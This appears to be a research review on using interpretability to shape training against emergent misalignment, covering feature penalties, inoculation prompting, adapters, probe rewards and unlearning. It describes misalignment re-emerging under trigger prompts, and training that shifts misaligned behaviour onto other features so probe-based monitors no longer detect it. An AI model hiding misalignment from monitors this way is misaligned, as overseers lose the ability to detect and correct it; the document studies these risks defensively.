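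Ordinary fine-tuning made 40 percent of answers to the test questions misaligned. A strong penalty reduced this to 2.8 percent but made 12 percent of answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 largely prevented the incoherence, and misalignment still fell from 38 to 3 percent. The features found with financial advice also worked for other kinds of training data. Across six subjects, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93 percent on average, but it increased incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points and lowered performance on the intended task by 4 percent in relative terms.

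Ustaomeroglu and Qu also penalised random features, and features that had changed most but had not passed the causal tests. These penalties reduced misalignment only partly or not at all. Since the rest of the training was the same, this is good evidence that knowing which features caused the behaviour made the training more effective. However, the 20 features were selected automatically, and nobody needed to know what they meant or how the rest of the network used them.

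### Similar results without an explanation

An engineer can also use a prompt to induce an unwanted trait during training. In inoculation prompting, the training prompts include an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which the engineer later leaves out. Because the instruction already produces the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it. In one of Drake and Eberstadt's experiments with insecure code, inoculation prompting reduced misaligned answers from 4.75 percent to zero.

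Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that their penalty balanced safety and task performance better than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. Samyani found that preventative steering matched or beat inoculation prompting in several experiments. But a commenter objected that the misalignment tests used only eight questions, and that the misalignment rate without intervention was as low as 1.4 percent in one experiment, which leaves little room to measure an improvement.

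*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared methods more broadly, in nine experiments on five model families. Each dataset taught a wanted trait, such as answering in French, along with an unwanted one. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering gave better trade-offs on average than concept ablation fine-tuning. The researchers' own method did better still, though with wide margins of error. They trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to produce the unwanted trait. They kept the adapter attached and frozen while the model learned the task, then discarded it.

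An adapter requires examples of the trait and access to the weights, but no explanation of how the network produces the trait. It also worked in three experiments where no prompt could reliably elicit the unwanted behaviour, such as writing in an unfamiliar cipher. Preventative steering worked well in two of these, and inoculation prompting was among the worst methods. The advantage over prompts therefore did not depend on explaining the network. Riché and colleagues did not test BLOCK-EM, so it is unclear whether causally tested features would do better than an adapter.

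### Rewards built from internal features

Reinforcement learning is expensive when scoring an answer requires checking its facts. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro label examples using web searches, then trained probes on Gemma-3-12B's activations to imitate those labels. Some probes flagged claims that were probably false, and Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct each one. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and training rewarded high scores.

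The complete system, which combined reinforcement learning with probes and inserted corrections, produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model hallucinating less on its own, 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which reduced hallucinations in the text that followed, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the same probes and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, the original model hallucinated about 31 percent less. Most of the improvement therefore depends on keeping the probes in use, and the lasting change to the model is modest.

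The training did little harm to the model's other abilities. Its MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2 percent, and nine other benchmarks changed by one point or less. The model also made about as many factual claims as before, so it had not simply become vaguer. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini.

This is a large saving, but it doesn't show that the probes were a better reward for training the model than another would have been. When the researchers used the probes to choose the best of 256 proposed corrections, the success rate was nearly 15 points higher than when Gemma rated the corrections in words. But the probes had been trained on Gemini's labels, while Gemma rated the corrections without that training. A fairer test would train a text-based judge on the same labels and use it as the reward in the same reinforcement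 learning.

### Turning features into permanent edits

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compares training guided by SAE features with two existing unlearning methods, RMU and ELM. CRISP finds features that are more active on hazardous text than on harmless text about the same field, then fine-tunes the model to suppress them on the hazardous text. RMU pushes whole activation vectors for hazardous text towards a random direction, and ELM trains the model to respond as it would to a harmless subject. The table gives the results for hazardous biology in Llama-3.1-8B. Fluency runs from 0 to 2, and the other columns give the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

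| Method | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No unlearning | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| ELM | 41.4 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |

CRISP removed more hazardous knowledge than the other methods and did the least damage. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, RMU removed slightly more, but CRISP preserved more knowledge of ordinary biology. The features probably helped to separate the two kinds of knowledge, although the methods' training objectives also differ in other ways. Belinkov (2025), in *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, presents this line of work as a way to make a model less risky while keeping it useful, but says that interpretability has so far dealt with simple tasks and small models.

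That limitation applies even more to *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025), which turns SAE features into weight edits without further training. The method multiplies each weight in an image classifier's final layer by

max(0, 1 − α|c|),

where c is the chosen feature's contribution to the activation that the weight multiplies, and α is the strength of the edit. With α at 2, a weight of 0.8 falls to 0.32 if c is 0.3 and stays the same if c is zero.

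Suppressing the main feature for churches reduced a ten-class model's accuracy on churches to almost zero and hardly affected the other classes. However, ROME and ordinary steering with SAE features did about as well. Deleting the model's score for "church" would also have stopped it from naming churches, with no need for an explanation. Suppressing a tower feature shared between classes made the model worse at recognising petrol pumps but left churches largely unaffected, probably because churches have other distinctive features.

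Flovik tested two networks, ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16, which are far smaller than current language models. Side effects were larger with a dataset of 100 classes. The edits change only how the final layer uses a feature and leave the earlier layers that compute it unchanged.

### When the old behaviour returns

A change to the weights can still be temporary. Suppose a behaviour depends on ten steps and an edit disables only the last. Later training then has to restore only that step. This is one reason removed abilities can return after little further training. For example, Guo and colleagues made models forget which sports certain athletes played, and many of those facts returned this way.

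Later training can undo an edit's effect on behaviour without reversing the edit itself. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined five models with steering built into their weights. Routine fine-tuning undid much of the steering's effect on behaviour but almost none of the change to the weights, which suggests that training made other changes that bypassed it. An engineer who checked only whether the edited weights were still in place would miss the lost effect.

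Sometimes a suppressed behaviour returns without any further training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied models whose training data encouraged them to identify as Hitler. After training with one inoculation prompt, the models did so in none of their answers under normal conditions, but in 90 percent when the researchers put the prompt back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt was more likely to bring back a suppressed behaviour if it produced activations similar to those during training. The evidence is correlational, but researchers can use this similarity to look for dangerous prompts.

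Discarding an adapter may avoid this problem, since no later prompt can reattach it. Riché and colleagues found no new triggers for the simplest version of their adapter, even with an automated search. Two versions that were more complicated kept more of the wanted trait but had some triggers.

### When training makes an explanation false

Suppose a model gives misaligned answers when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 4, and h₁ normally supplies nearly all of the total. The explanation that h₁ drives the misalignment is then correct. But if researchers penalise h₁ while the training data still favour misaligned answers, training can raise h₂ instead. Eventually h₁ stays near zero while the model still gives misaligned answers, so the explanation no longer holds and a monitor that reads h₁ detects nothing.

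Similarly, when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. They considered three possible causes: the features might have changed their meaning, later layers might have bypassed the penalty, or other features at the same layer might have taken over their role.

The SAE still reconstructed the activations well, which is weak evidence that its features had not changed meaning. Misalignment also returned when the researchers froze the later layers, so the bypass did not depend on changes there. Replacing layer 20's activations with the original model's during generation removed the misalignment, which showed that the signal was already present at that layer. When the researchers searched layer 20 again, they found other features that could control the behaviour. Penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower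 during extended training. The first explanation had become incomplete, but the researchers could update it and use it again.

Training against a probe carries a similar risk. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that, in models with about one billion weights, the original probes still detected toxicity after training on preferences between answers, but not after supervised fine-tuning. Newly trained probes were accurate in both cases, so the models still contained information about toxicity. But training a new probe requires labelled examples, which are easy to get for toxic text and much harder to get for deception that nobody has noticed.

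Prasad and colleagues reduced the risk by applying their reward probes to a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model could therefore raise its reward only by changing what it wrote, not by rearranging its own activations. It could still have learned to write text that misled the probes, but its corrections improved during training, according to checks by Gemini. The probes also worked about equally well on the trained model's own activations. The researchers accept that evasion might appear with more training.

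A stricter test would hold some probes out of training and compare their readings with those of the probes used for the reward. If the two sets began to disagree, researchers would know that the reward no longer measured the same thing.

### Changes to released models

Orgad and colleagues observe that developers still align models mainly by fine-tuning them and selecting data, rather than by acting on an understanding of the network. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says the findings will inform the release of future models and their safeguards. That statement covers all kinds of evaluations and does not identify a change made because of something researchers found inside the model.

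The evidence is more direct for inoculation prompting, which requires no such finding. Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in production reinforcement learning.
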